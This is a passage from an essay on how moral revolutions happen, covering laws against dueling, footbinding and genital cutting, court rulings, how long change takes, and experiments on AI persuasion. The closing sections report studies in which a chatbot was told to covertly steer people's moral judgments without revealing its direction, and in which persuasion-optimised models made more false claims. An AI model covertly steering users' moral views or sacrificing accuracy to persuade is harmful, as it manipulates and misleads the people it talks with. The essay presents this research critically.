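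So equal status seems to matter less for making people like one another than for making them see each other's claims. It may also have to last, since the Norwegian men's more egalitarian attitudes faded once they stopped living and working closely with women of the same rank. A gay man who came out to his family, by contrast, was already a son or brother and kept that place if they accepted him. Slaves couldn't have this kind of contact because their place in the household was itself in dispute.

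Contact may still have helped women once they had a movement. Men held nearly all the seats in the parliaments that gave women the vote, and most of those men had wives, sisters or daughters who could ask them how they meant to vote. These family ties gave organized women a way to reach almost every man in power without threatening him, though such ties had existed for centuries without producing a suffrage law.

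## Law and institutions: when bans worked and when they failed

Once a parliament gave women the vote, officials could carry out most of the change by accepting their ballots. Laws against dueling, footbinding and female genital cutting had to change what people did at home or among friends, usually out of officials' sight. Most of these laws failed, some for centuries. A few, such as China's 1912 ban on footbinding, seem to have worked within years, though the practices had already begun to decline for other reasons.

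### Bans that failed

China's Manchu conquerors banned footbinding in 1665 and 1847 without success. Mackie notes that some Chinese valued footbinding because it set them apart from barbarian invaders. An edict from foreign rulers gave a family no reason to think its neighbors were ready to stop.

Louis XIII outlawed dueling in France in 1626, and both he and Louis XIV executed officers who took part. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014) cites an estimate that French officers still fought about 10,000 duels, with over 4,000 deaths, in the last thirty years of Louis XIV's reign, which ended in 1715.

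The best-documented failures come from colonial Kenya. The Kikuyu cut girls as part of *irua*, the initiation that made a girl a marriageable adult. In 1926 Britain's East African governors endorsed one Kikuyu council's rule that required operators to have a license and let them remove only the clitoris. Other councils adopted similar rules without protest, but people ignored them, according to Pedersen's *National Bodies, Unspeakable Acts* (1991). In 1929 some Protestant missions began to refuse communion to Christians who would not renounce cutting. The missions also controlled access to schooling, so their disapproval had real consequences.

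The Kikuyu Central Association, a political group, had until then campaigned mainly for the return of land the British had taken for settlers. It now called on chiefs to defend the custom. Protesters sang and danced the *Muthirigo*, in which they accused missionaries and officials of corrupting girls and stealing land. The Church of Scotland's mission responded by requiring its teachers to renounce both cutting and the association. The mission lost nine-tenths of its communicants in a month, and families boycotted its schools.

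The mission later claimed that the Kikuyu would probably have abandoned cutting by 1931 if the association had not made it a national symbol. Pedersen rejects the idea that the custom had been dying out. But the campaign gave people a new reason to keep it, since cutting now also showed loyalty to a Kikuyu nation. In January 1930 Sidney Webb, the British colonial secretary, asked Kenya's governor to aim for total abolition, but by the end of the year Webb no longer wanted him to act.

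Officials in Meru, a district near the Kikuyu areas, tried an outright ban on female circumcision in 1956. Thomas (1996) reconstructs the episode from official records and interviews in *Ngaitana (I will circumcise myself)*. The district commissioner proposed the ban during the Mau Mau rebellion against British rule, and an all-male council of elders approved it unanimously. One former headman recalled that nobody could argue with the authorities at such a time. Women had no say in the decision, although initiation was their business and a woman traditionally gained authority in the community when her eldest child was ready for it.

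Girls defied the ban by buying razor blades and going into the bush to cut one another. In one place they did this while their parents were listening to the headman announce the ban. The first girls were about thirteen or fourteen, but some in later groups were eight or younger. Many made only shallow cuts, and older women then cut some of them again. Over three years prosecutors charged more than 2,400 people, a third of them the girls themselves, and thousands more probably paid fines locally. One court fined a shepherd 400 shillings, which was eight months' wages. Headmen and guards ate the bulls and goats that families paid as fines, so they profited from the offenses they were supposed to prevent. The prosecutions had stopped by March 1959, when probably few adolescent girls remained uncut.

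The former headman who said that nobody could argue with the authorities also thought the ban had increased cutting. He believed that without it, more families would have given up the practice as Christianity spread. He may be right about some families. But nearly every girl in Meru already expected to undergo cutting, so the ban may mainly have made it happen at a younger age. Its long-term effect is less clear. Secret cutting, without the feasts and teaching, looked like a poor imitation of initiation, and Thomas argues that this helped persuade some households that girls didn't need initiation. Many of the women she interviewed from that generation had chosen not to have their daughters cut, although she interviewed mostly in areas with a longer history of schools and churches.

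### Penalties, signals and payoffs

A law can change what people do in three ways:

1. It can threaten a penalty, which has little effect if offenders are unlikely to be caught.
2. It can signal what other people approve of, which is its expressive effect.
3. It can change what people gain by keeping the old practice. A government can make schooling, public office or pensions depend on giving it up, or set up courts that do the same job as the practice.

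Some laws combine penalties with statements about what is honorable. The British army's 1844 Articles of War threatened duelists with the loss of their commissions and also declared that an honorable man could apologize.

The Kenyan missions relied on the third method. A place at a mission school was valuable, but Kikuyu families generally considered an uncut girl unmarriageable, so many gave up the place. In Meru the ban was a poor signal of opinion because people couldn't tell whose decision it was. A white settler wrote that ordinary men told him, "It is not our will." The elders told them the ban came from the government, and the district commissioner said it came from the elders.

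Officials in Kenya did not foresee either reaction. *Creating and Enforcing Norms*, an article on law and economics, concludes that governments should try to influence norms less because the effects are so hard to predict.

### Why nobody reports the offense

French courts could seldom punish a duel unless a witness reported it. In a VoxEU summary of their work, Acemoglu and Jackson blame the failure of the bans partly on this, since witnesses usually shared the duelists' code. Many other laws also depend on informers. Acemoglu and Jackson cite figures from 2014 in which tips exposed 42.2 percent of workplace frauds, while law enforcement agencies detected only 2.2 percent.

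The published version of their paper (2017) builds a model on this. Each person chooses how far to go in some behavior, such as evading taxes, and then deals with a partner from the previous generation. People have their own tastes but also suffer a loss that grows with the square of the gap between their behavior and their partner's. A law sets an upper limit, and anyone caught above it pays a fine and has to come down to it. Only people who have obeyed the law can inform on others, because an investigation would also expose the informer.

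To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that people care only about matching their elders and that everyone's behavior is at level 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The police catch 5 percent of offenders without help, and the fine is 40, in the same units as the loss from a mismatch.

The government now sets the limit at 2. A young person who obeys is four levels away from an older partner and loses 4² = 16. If the young person stays at 6, the partner has no reason to inform, because the young person would be forced down to 2 and the partner would lose 16 as well. The only risk is the police, who impose the fine of 40 and enforce the limit 5 percent of the time, so the expected loss from breaking the law is 0.05 × (40 + 16) = 2.8. That is much less than 16, so everyone breaks the law. These people can't inform on the next generation either, because they are offenders themselves.

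Suppose instead that the government sets the limit at 5 and lowers it by one level in each generation. A young person who obeys loses only 1² = 1, while one who stays at the elders' level loses 0.05 × (40 + 1) = 2.05, so everyone obeys. After four generations everyone is at 2. If a young person then returned to 6, an older partner would gain by informing, because it would reduce the partner's loss from 16 to zero. The limit and the fine are now the same as in the abrupt case, but neighbors help to enforce the law.

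In the full model, people's own tastes matter too, so a few begin to obey even an abrupt law, but society settles into the outcome with the least compliance. Informing on offenders also works badly in the model when they can choose one another as partners, as duelists did. A very strict law can weaken other laws, because people who break it can no longer safely report other offenses.

Governments tightened smoking bans gradually, starting with places such as restaurants and cinemas and then adding offices, and attitudes changed along the way. Female genital cutting in Kenya is harder for the model to explain. The rules of the 1920s called for a less severe operation, which was a smaller step than abolition, but people ignored them. In the 1930s officials in Meru trained operators in the milder procedure and gave them permits, yet a missionary saw an operator perform the more severe form in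 1939. The model can explain this only if officials had almost no chance of catching anyone, because even a small step needs some enforcement at first.

Abrupt laws can also succeed. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of civil rights legislation in the American South, where racial discrimination was still very common in the late 1950s. Federal enforcement changed both behavior and norms. It did not depend on white southerners reporting one another, because the federal government put its own resources behind the law and black southerners had strong reason to report violations. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, people who suffer enough from someone's behavior will obey the law themselves so that they can report it. Victims of footbinding and dueling were less likely to do this, because a six-year-old could hardly report her mother and a duelist usually didn't want to report his opponent.

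### What a court ruling signals

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry anywhere in the country. The ruling is a good test of law's expressive effect because people who merely disapproved faced no penalty.

Tankard and Paluck's (2017) *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* reports two studies, the first of which took place before the ruling and involved more than 1,600 people, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some read a made-up expert opinion that the Court would probably rule in favor of same-sex marriage, and others read that it probably would not. Those who expected a favorable ruling thought other Americans were more supportive, and they became more supportive themselves.

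The second study surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March and late July. After the real ruling, their estimates of public support for same-sex marriage rose, but their own opinions did not reliably change. Tankard suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* that personal opinions are harder to move because they are tied to other views, such as religious ones.

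Everyone heard about the ruling at the same time, so this study had no comparison group. People may also have been responding to the celebrations, when rainbow colors lit the White House and wedding photographs filled social media. Paluck and her colleagues raise this possibility in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*

The Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion helps separate the two explanations, because much of the visible public reaction opposed the Court. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023) surveyed Americans before a draft of the ruling leaked, after the leak and after the announcement. Between the second and third surveys, people's estimates of public support for legal abortion rose by about 2 percentage points. If people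 had simply taken the ruling as a sign of public opinion, their estimates should have fallen. Personal opinions about abortion mostly stayed the same. Clark and colleagues argue that extensive coverage of the opposition probably made people notice how many others disagreed with the Court.

The Court did have some direct influence. Republicans became more likely to say that it should overturn the old precedent. The public also moved its estimate of when a fetus can survive outside the womb to earlier in pregnancy, perhaps because the case concerned a 15-week limit. But the Court's perceived legitimacy among Democrats fell by about 11 points on the survey's scale, so a court that rules against public opinion may have less influence the next time.

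Personal attitudes may take longer to change than these studies could measure. The psychologist Eric Hehman and his colleagues used surveys of nearly a million people over about 12 years, and Inverse reports that anti-gay bias was already falling but fell twice as fast after states legalized same-sex marriage. According to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.*, the decline was sharper in states that had legalized it themselves. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because states may have legalized same-sex marriage just as local attitudes were starting to change faster. A ruling also doesn't guarantee lasting acceptance, since support for same-sex marriage has slipped in the last few years.

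### Which bans held

Bans on these practices have tended to hold where many people had already stopped.

| Ban | Before the ban | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling, France, 1626 | Officers and nobles expected one another to fight | Thousands of duels 60 to 90 years later |
| Footbinding, China, 1665 | Normal practice | No visible effect |
| Genital cutting, Meru, 1956 | All but a few dozen girls expected it | Mass defiance, and no prosecutions after early 1959 |
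| Dueling, British army, 1844 | Already declining | Very rare by the 1850s |
| Footbinding, China, 1912 | Declining in the larger cities | Success in many places, evasion in some textile villages |
| Footbinding, Taiwan, 1915 | Declining among girls for over a decade | 11 percent of Hoklo women had bound feet by 1920 |

This pattern doesn't show that the later bans achieved much. Governments often ban a practice because opinion has already turned against it, so a ban passed halfway through a decline can easily get credit for the rest. The surveys of elderly Chinese women found no sign that hearing of a ban had made a difference. Still, a late ban could help if, as in Acemoglu and Jackson's model, people who have already stopped gain by informing on those who haven't.

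Parliament passed the 1833 Act abolishing British slavery before most owners had given it up. The law could work without owners informing on one another, because magistrates enforced it, the British public supported it, and freed people could complain if an owner broke it. The number of people who have already left a practice matters most when the law depends on the cooperation of those who still follow it, as it did with dueling and footbinding.

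### Whether a change completed by law is free of force

A ban backed by state punishment involves force, but moral changes depend on that force to different degrees. One way to judge how much is to ask what would have happened if the government had repealed the law a year later. British officers would probably not have returned to dueling in large numbers, since the custom was already declining when the army changed its rules. Most Caribbean planters would have kept their slaves in 1834 if the law had let them, so emancipation depended on force more than the end of dueling did. Taiwan's ban on footbinding is harder to judge because there was no count of women with bound feet just before it.

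The repeal test can miss force that came earlier. If a ban pushes a practice past its tipping point, families may not want to return to it after the government repeals the law, even though some of them stopped because of a threat. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, neighbors who inform also rely on the state to collect the fine. The same-sex marriage ruling is different because it required officials to recognize marriages and left private citizens free to disapprove. Any effect it had on perceived norms involved very little force against the people whose perceptions changed.

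We also have to count the force used in the practice itself. In December 1929, according to Hansard, the Duchess of Atholl asked in Parliament about a Kikuyu girl who had been cut against her will, although her local council had forbidden the operation. An effective ban would have protected her from force. The Meru ban threatened parents for a similar purpose, but it also punished hundreds of girls who had chosen to be cut, and it did not end the practice.

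Avoiding force did not prevent backlash either. The Kenyan missions could not imprison or fine anyone. Their main sanctions were withholding communion and dismissing teachers, but these still led to the largest popular protest the British government had yet faced among the Kikuyu.

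## How long moral revolutions took

The last duel between two Englishmen on English soil was probably in 1852, ten years after reformers founded the first British society against dueling. Missionaries in Kenya began to refuse communion over genital cutting in 1929, and almost a century later some Kenyan families still have their daughters cut. Such durations depend on when the counting starts and stops, so the large difference in speed between the two campaigns is less certain than it seems.

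In the table below, lead time starts with the first organized opposition, and transition time starts when the practice begins to decline rapidly. Most of the dates are approximate.

| Case | First known criticism | First organized opposition | Rapid decline begins | Rare by | Lead time | Transition time | Force used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling, Britain | 9th century | 1842 | About 1840 | About 1850 | None | 10 years | A little: dismissals from the army |
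| Footbinding, Tinghsien | 13th century | 1874 | About 1906 | About 1926 | 32 years | 20 years | A ban from 1912, with patchy enforcement |
| Footbinding, Taiwan | 13th century | 1895 | About 1905 | About 1920 | 10 years | 15 years | A ban on binding girls' feet in 1915 |
| Slave trade, Britain | 1680s | 1787 | 1806 | 1808 | 19 years | 2 years | A law, then naval patrols |
| Slavery, British colonies | 1680s | 1823 | 1834 | 1838 | 11 years | 4 years | Revolts, then a law |
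| Slavery, worldwide | Antiquity | 1770s | 1830s | 1981, in law | 60 years | 150 years | Revolutions, wars, patrols and laws |
| Disapproval of same-sex relationships, US | 1780s | 1950 | Mid-1990s | Not yet | 45 years | Unfinished after 30 years | Court rulings that bound officials |
| Female genital cutting | By the 1920s | 1920s | Varies by country | Not yet | Varies | Unfinished | Bans, fines and some prison terms |

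The fastest transitions are the ones that a law completed. The Sentience Institute's chronology of British abolition includes the Foreign Slave Trade Act of 1806, which stopped British merchants from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. The general ban followed within two years, but other countries' ships kept carrying slaves for decades. Slavery itself took far longer to end. Mauritania, the last country to abolish it, did so in 1981, and millions of people still live in illegal forced labor.

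In the American case, some states had upheld the older view by force, treating sex between men as a crime until 2003, so the change reduced the use of force overall. There is no single timetable for the decline of genital cutting. In Kenya, the share of women aged 15 to 49 who had been cut fell from 38 percent in 1998 to 15 percent in 2022, according to national health surveys, but this decline came generations after the missions' campaign.

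### One case, several durations

Mackie, counting from the start of the custom, wrote that footbinding lasted a thousand years and ended in a single generation. Counting from the start of organized opposition gives about forty years, from the first pledge society in 1874 to the ban of 1912. For a mother in Tinghsien, the count might start later. The first society met in Xiamen, about a thousand miles to the south, and she may not have heard of any opponent until after 1900.

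The date to count from is even less certain for dueling. The Church condemned trial by combat in the ninth century, but Corfield (2019), in *Controlling Street Violence & Learning from the Demise of Duelling*, dates the private duel to the sixteenth century, so a count from that condemnation would start before the practice existed. Counting from Sir Francis Bacon's prosecutions in 1614 gives a lead time of about 225 years, but counting from the society of 1842 gives none, because dueling was probably already in decline by then.

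It is also hard to say when that decline began. Corfield cites a count of 236 duels around London between 1660 and 1830, fewer than 1.5 a year. The rate peaked at 4.5 a year between 1776 and 1800, which suggests that the decline started around 1800 and took fifty years. But the Kent homicide figures in *Killing with Courtesy* suggest a sudden drop. Shootings made up 26 percent of homicides in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 11 percent in the 1810s, 16 percent in the 1820s, 17 percent in the 1830s and 2 percent in the 1840s. Neither series can settle the question, because London had only a few duels a year among about a million people even at the peak, and the Kent figures include shootings of every kind.

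The career of George Smythe, a member of Parliament, shows how gradually dueling could end. *A 'new Canterbury Tale'* (Lloyd-Jones, 2025) describes four quarrels that nearly led him to a duel before he fought one in 1852. An apology ended the first, in 1841. The Speaker of the House of Commons made him promise to drop the second, in 1844, and a London court required £500 bail and a year's good behavior after the third, in 1847. The fourth ended in 1849 after months of negotiation. Duels had become rare by then, but Smythe, at least, still thought a gentleman could threaten one. His opponent in 1852, Frederick Romilly, lost his seat in the election that summer, and Romilly's committee blamed the duel.

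For slavery, the lead time depends on whose opposition counts. Christopher Brown stresses in his interview with 80,000 Hours that enslaved people resisted long before anyone founded an antislavery society. In the Americas, some escaped and founded maroon communities, which were free settlements in the backcountry. If those communities count as organized opposition, the lead time grows by more than two centuries. Counting from the first antislavery societies mostly measures how long it took people with political influence to join the opposition.

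In Taiwan, the share of women with bound feet fell from 68 to 11 percent in fifteen years, which *what led to the demise of foot binding*, an online essay, suggests may be the fastest cultural change in human history. That share counts all women living with bound feet, and it could fall so quickly because grown women took off their bandages. Cheng and colleagues found that younger women were more likely to do this, since their feet were softer and they had more years left to benefit. In Tinghsien, mothers had stopped binding girls' feet by about 1926, but about half of all females there still had bound feet in 1929. The two places look much more alike when only new cases are counted, because in Taiwan the binding of girls fell over roughly the twenty years before the ban of 1915.

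This matters most for genital cutting, which nobody can undo. If every family stopped tomorrow, women would still be living with the consequences near the end of the century. Campaigners should therefore measure their progress by how many of the youngest girls are cut.

### Campaigns that failed or went backward

Philosophers picked most of these cases because they were dramatic successes, which biases the sample. The definition of a moral revolution adds to the bias by excluding any change that takes longer than a few decades. Suppose 100 campaigns start in the same year. Ten succeed within 50 years, 20 more within 150 years, and the other 70 never do. Someone who studies only the first ten will conclude that moral change takes less than 50 years, although a new campaign has only a 10 percent chance of succeeding that soon.

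American temperance reformers twice seemed to be winning. They founded a national society in 1826 and asked people to pledge to give up spirits, and later all alcohol. The historian W. J. Rorabaugh estimated that the average adult's drinking fell by more than half between 1830 and 1840. About a dozen states followed Maine in banning the sale of alcohol in the 1850s, but most soon gave up their bans. A second campaign won a constitutional amendment in 1919, and national Prohibition began the next year. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that drinking first fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70 percent while the ban was still in force. Congress and the states repealed the amendment in 1933.

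In 1921, a historian could reasonably have listed temperance beside abolition as a successful moral revolution. The campaigners wanted Americans to believe that drinking is wrong in itself, but most Americans came to reject that idea. The movement still partly succeeded, because Americans have never gone back to drinking as much as they did in 1830.

The reversal after Reconstruction, the period of federal oversight of the South that followed the Civil War, did far more harm. Constitutional amendments had made former slaves citizens and given black men the vote, and roughly 2,000 black men held public office. White southerners fought this with terror. After the federal government stopped using troops to protect the last Reconstruction governments in 1877, southern states gradually rewrote their laws to keep black men from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896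 and about 1,300 in 1904. Black southerners had no dependable right to vote until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

For a century after American abolition, the law still upheld the racial hierarchy that slavery had supported. Many white southerners had accepted black men's votes only under compulsion, and they took those votes away once the compulsion weakened. Abolition looks quicker and more permanent than this because legal slavery itself did not return.

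Opponents of the American death penalty have also seen their victories reversed. Harris (2021) notes in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* that some states abolished it early in the twentieth century, then restored it and never abolished it again. In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty laws then in force, which provoked a strong backlash. States wrote new laws, and the Court upheld several of them in 1976. Harris suggests that abolishing a practice too early may reduce the chance of lasting success.

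Other campaigns have stalled without coming close to success. British vegetarians founded a national society in 1847, only a few years after the societies against dueling, and ancient writers had already made moral arguments against eating animals. More than 175 years later, vegetarians are still a small minority in Britain, and the world produces about five times as much meat as it did in 1961. The campaign may still succeed, and nobody can tell from its age alone whether it is slow or has failed.

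### Comparing movements systematically

One remedy for selection bias is to study weak and failed movements alongside the famous successes. Harris did this for the Sentience Institute. He scored movements on 43 measures, using the institute's studies of British antislavery, Fair Trade, and the American campaigns against abortion, against the death penalty and for prisoners' rights, along with several case studies by other researchers. The more successful movements tended to put more of their resources into education and changing attitudes. The prisoners' rights movement won small improvements in prison conditions while the number of prisoners kept growing, and Fair Trade still covers only a small share of world trade.

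The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. The 43 measures form 903 possible pairs, and if none were truly related, about 45 would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance. Harris did not test every pair, left out correlations he thought misleading, and used the statistics as only one aid to his judgment. The sample also isn't random. Harris explains in *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* that he preferred movements resembling the campaign for farmed animals, whose beneficiaries can't lead it.

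Harris also gives an example of what can go wrong when campaigners study only successes. In 2019 Roger Hallam, a founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, claimed that episodes of successful civil resistance last three to six months. After three years of intermittent protest, the group had arguably achieved one of its three goals. Harris suspects that its leaders relied too much on movements in which people fought for their own rights, such as American civil rights. Even if Hallam's claim was true of the successes, it would also have been a poor guide because it left out how many campaigns had protested for six months and failed.

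### What set the pace

Whole colonies depended on slavery, while no industry depended on dueling. Christopher Brown accepts a comparison between slavery and fossil fuels because people built much of their daily lives around both. Harris found that opponents of slavery and of the death penalty won their first laws in places that made little use of either. But how much a practice's defenders stand to lose doesn't predict very well how quickly it ends. Dueling lasted for three centuries, while British colonial slavery ended within about fifty years of the first national campaign against the slave trade. The size of the potential loss is a better guide to how much force or compensation a change will need.

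Unlike slavery, footbinding and genital cutting are harms that parents have to repeat for every new daughter, so the custom can end within a generation without anyone giving up property. But the change starts slowly for the same reason. In a village where ten girls reach the usual age each year, families see at most ten new decisions a year, and they may wait another decade to learn whom those girls can marry.

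Generational replacement determined the speed of some changes but hardly affected others. It explains at most about two-thirds of the rise in American support for same-sex marriage, and very little of the final collapse of dueling. Smythe was 34 when he fought Romilly, and most of the officers who had learned the old code as young men were still alive when dueling stopped in their regiments.

Slow communication was a smaller obstacle than it might seem. British abolitionists had only print, coaches and traveling organizers, but they gathered their largest petitions against the slave trade within five years of founding their society. Parliament then took another fifteen years to ban the trade, mainly for political reasons that faster news would have done little to change.

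### What faster communication would shorten

Faster communication should help most where people misjudge one another. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that people learn unwritten norms by watching what others do and punish. These norms can change quickly once each person's change encourages the next. One of their examples is smoking in public, which people began to discourage informally well before comprehensive bans. They add that other norms, even harmful ones, stay fixed for very long periods.

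Footbinding suggests why news alone may not be enough to end a custom. Hearing of a ban made no visible difference to whether village girls had their feet bound. Bossen and Gates note that the custom also survived the rebellions, famines and wars that drove masses of villagers from their homes. Some of those villagers must have brought news of other ways of living. If factory cloth ended footbinding in the villages, as Bossen and Gates argue, telephones would not have ended it much sooner.

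Faster communication could have helped change spread sooner from cities to villages where families cared mainly about what others would accept. It could also have helped isolated opponents of dueling or antigay laws find one another sooner. But it also helps a practice's defenders organize. Harris found weak evidence that laws are harder to pass when an issue attracts a lot of public attention, so a campaign that becomes widely known early may take longer to win.

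## Moral persuasion by AI in conversation

Anthony Benezet spread the case against slavery in pamphlets, so he couldn't answer readers' objections as they arose. A chatbot can reply within a second, for as long as the reader wants to argue. If moral arguments used to fail because few people heard them put well, AI systems might succeed with the same arguments. But better conversation should help much less if the arguments failed because listeners had too much to lose, as Anderson says of the powerful.

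### What human argument achieves

Studying ethics for a living doesn't seem to improve people's conduct. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) summarizes several studies that compared ethics professors with other professors. The ethicists were no more likely to answer students' emails, give to charity or return library books, and in 1930s Germany they were no less likely to join the Nazi party.

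Students seem to respond more. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,332 philosophy students were assigned to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The meat group read a ten-page article arguing that the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, then discussed it for 50 minutes. Campus food receipts, available for 495 students, showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 28 to 25 percent in the meat group and did not change in the charity group. The decline appeared to last several weeks. But the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were all vegetarians, and students could also watch a video of factory farms, so the argument may not have been the cause.

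The 2023 study dealt with both problems. It covered 730 students, used teaching assistants with varied diets and showed the film to only half of the discussion groups. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, with or without the film. Among the 113 students whose receipts were available, meat fell from 30 to 23 percent of purchases, and the drop was possibly larger among those who saw the film. Meat's share of purchases stayed the same among 226 students who were not taking the classes. So an hour or two of philosophy can change a daily habit, though about three-quarters of the meat buying continued. The change may not last. When Jalil and colleagues taught economics students about the effects of meat on health and the climate, meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent of their purchases and was back near its old level by the end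 of the school year.

The results for charity are less consistent. Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022), in *Engaging Charitable Giving*, had people read a philosophical argument for giving, a story about a child whom donations had helped, both, or an unrelated text. Schwitzgebel later wrote in *Nautilus* that the stories had raised donations but the arguments never had.

Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman wondered whether they had simply written bad arguments, so they held a contest. It drew 90 entries, mostly from philosophers, psychologists and behavioral economists (Schwitzgebel's blog, Splintered Mind, 2024). The winners, Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, pointed out that $25 can save a child in a developing country from going blind, then asked readers what they would give to save their own child's sight. In *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, a follow-up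 with 2,161 participants, people who read one of five especially promising arguments gave about $1 more than people who read a control text. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, still consider the evidence on rational appeals inconclusive. Good arguments probably increase giving a little, though ordinary ones may have no effect. This is encouraging for AI, since a system that talks with many people can quickly find out which arguments work.

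### Chatbots that changed moral judgments

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgments without telling them it was trying. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong, and each went through eight rounds:

1. The participant read about a mildly immoral act, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep, and rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9.
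2. The participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four rounds they discussed the act, and in the other four they discussed something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs are better.
3. The participant rated the act again right away, and once more about two weeks later.

The chatbot had instructions to make the act seem less wrong if the first rating was above 5 and more wrong if it was below 5. At exactly 5, the direction was random. The chatbot also had instructions to keep a neutral tone and never reveal which way it was steering.

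| Purpose of the conversation | Average rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the participant stricter | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Make the participant more lenient | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talk about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages come from the 26 people who experienced both kinds of steering and returned for the last rating. Among all 47 who returned, the lenient shift was slightly larger, from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing over the two weeks, but the changes after the first day were small enough to be due to chance.

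Apart from the small sample, the main problem is that the chatbot nearly always pushed people toward the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate the same thing again, and high ratings in the control rounds did fall over the two weeks. They didn't fall during the five minutes of small talk, so this drift doesn't explain the immediate effect. But five minutes of thinking about the teacher and the ruler might have made people's ratings more moderate even without the chatbot steering them. To rule this out, the study would have needed a chatbot that discussed the same act without taking a side.

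Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of being steered, because they found the steering chatbot as likable and convincing as the other one. This is weak evidence, since nobody asked participants whether they had noticed anything, and people can like someone who is obviously arguing for one side. The steering also had little consistent effect on how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoer deserved.

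Even if the effect is entirely real, it doesn't show that anyone's judgment improved. Someone who rated the teacher's act 3 and someone who rated it 7 would have heard opposite arguments about the same act, because the side the chatbot argued depended on the person's rating and not on whether that rating was right.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots they had built from the same model. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules that people should not break, and the other from whichever action would do the most good overall. Assigning the direction of persuasion at random makes this evidence stronger. Each group moved toward its own chatbot's principle, and the groups still differed by 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations two weeks later. Philosophers have argued about these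 principles for centuries. The two can't both be right where they conflict, so at least one chatbot was probably leading people away from the truth.

In a second experiment, 274 Americans gave their opinions on 11 new policies that the chatbots had never mentioned, such as compulsory organ donation and legal euthanasia. Talking with the rule-based chatbot made people more attached to moral rules, and stronger attachment was associated with less support for nearly all of the policies. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry about breaking a moral rule feel safer leaving things as they are. The link between principles and policies is only a correlation, but an AI that sought reform by teaching people stricter morals could make them less willing to accept change.

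### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model. In one experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

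The models used eight strategies. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when a model had only been told to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing, which had worked at voters' doors, did worse than that plain instruction, perhaps because a chatbot has no experiences of its own to exchange. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, although many people fear this kind of persuasion most.

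Fact-checking rated 81 percent of all the models' claims as accurate, but when one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. Combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, with nearly 30 percent of the claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive. An AI that was careful about the truth might therefore lose little persuasiveness, as long as it had enough true things to say.

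Lin and colleagues reported similar experiments in *Nature* in 2025, in which chatbots argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Likely Trump voters moved about 4 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 points toward candidates they had opposed. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

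AI now persuades people in written conversation better than expert human persuaders do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the assigned position, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with various groups of humans.

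The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than coached debaters. If speed is the whole explanation, the AI was more persuasive because it could present more of the case, not because it understood its listeners better than a good debater does.

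Most of the effect wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If opinions had kept fading at the rate the 2025 study found in the first month, almost nothing would have been left by then. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades early and a small part lasts. One conversation is not enough for a moral revolution, but people who use chatbots every day could have hundreds, and nobody has tested whether the effects add up.

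### From opinions to actions

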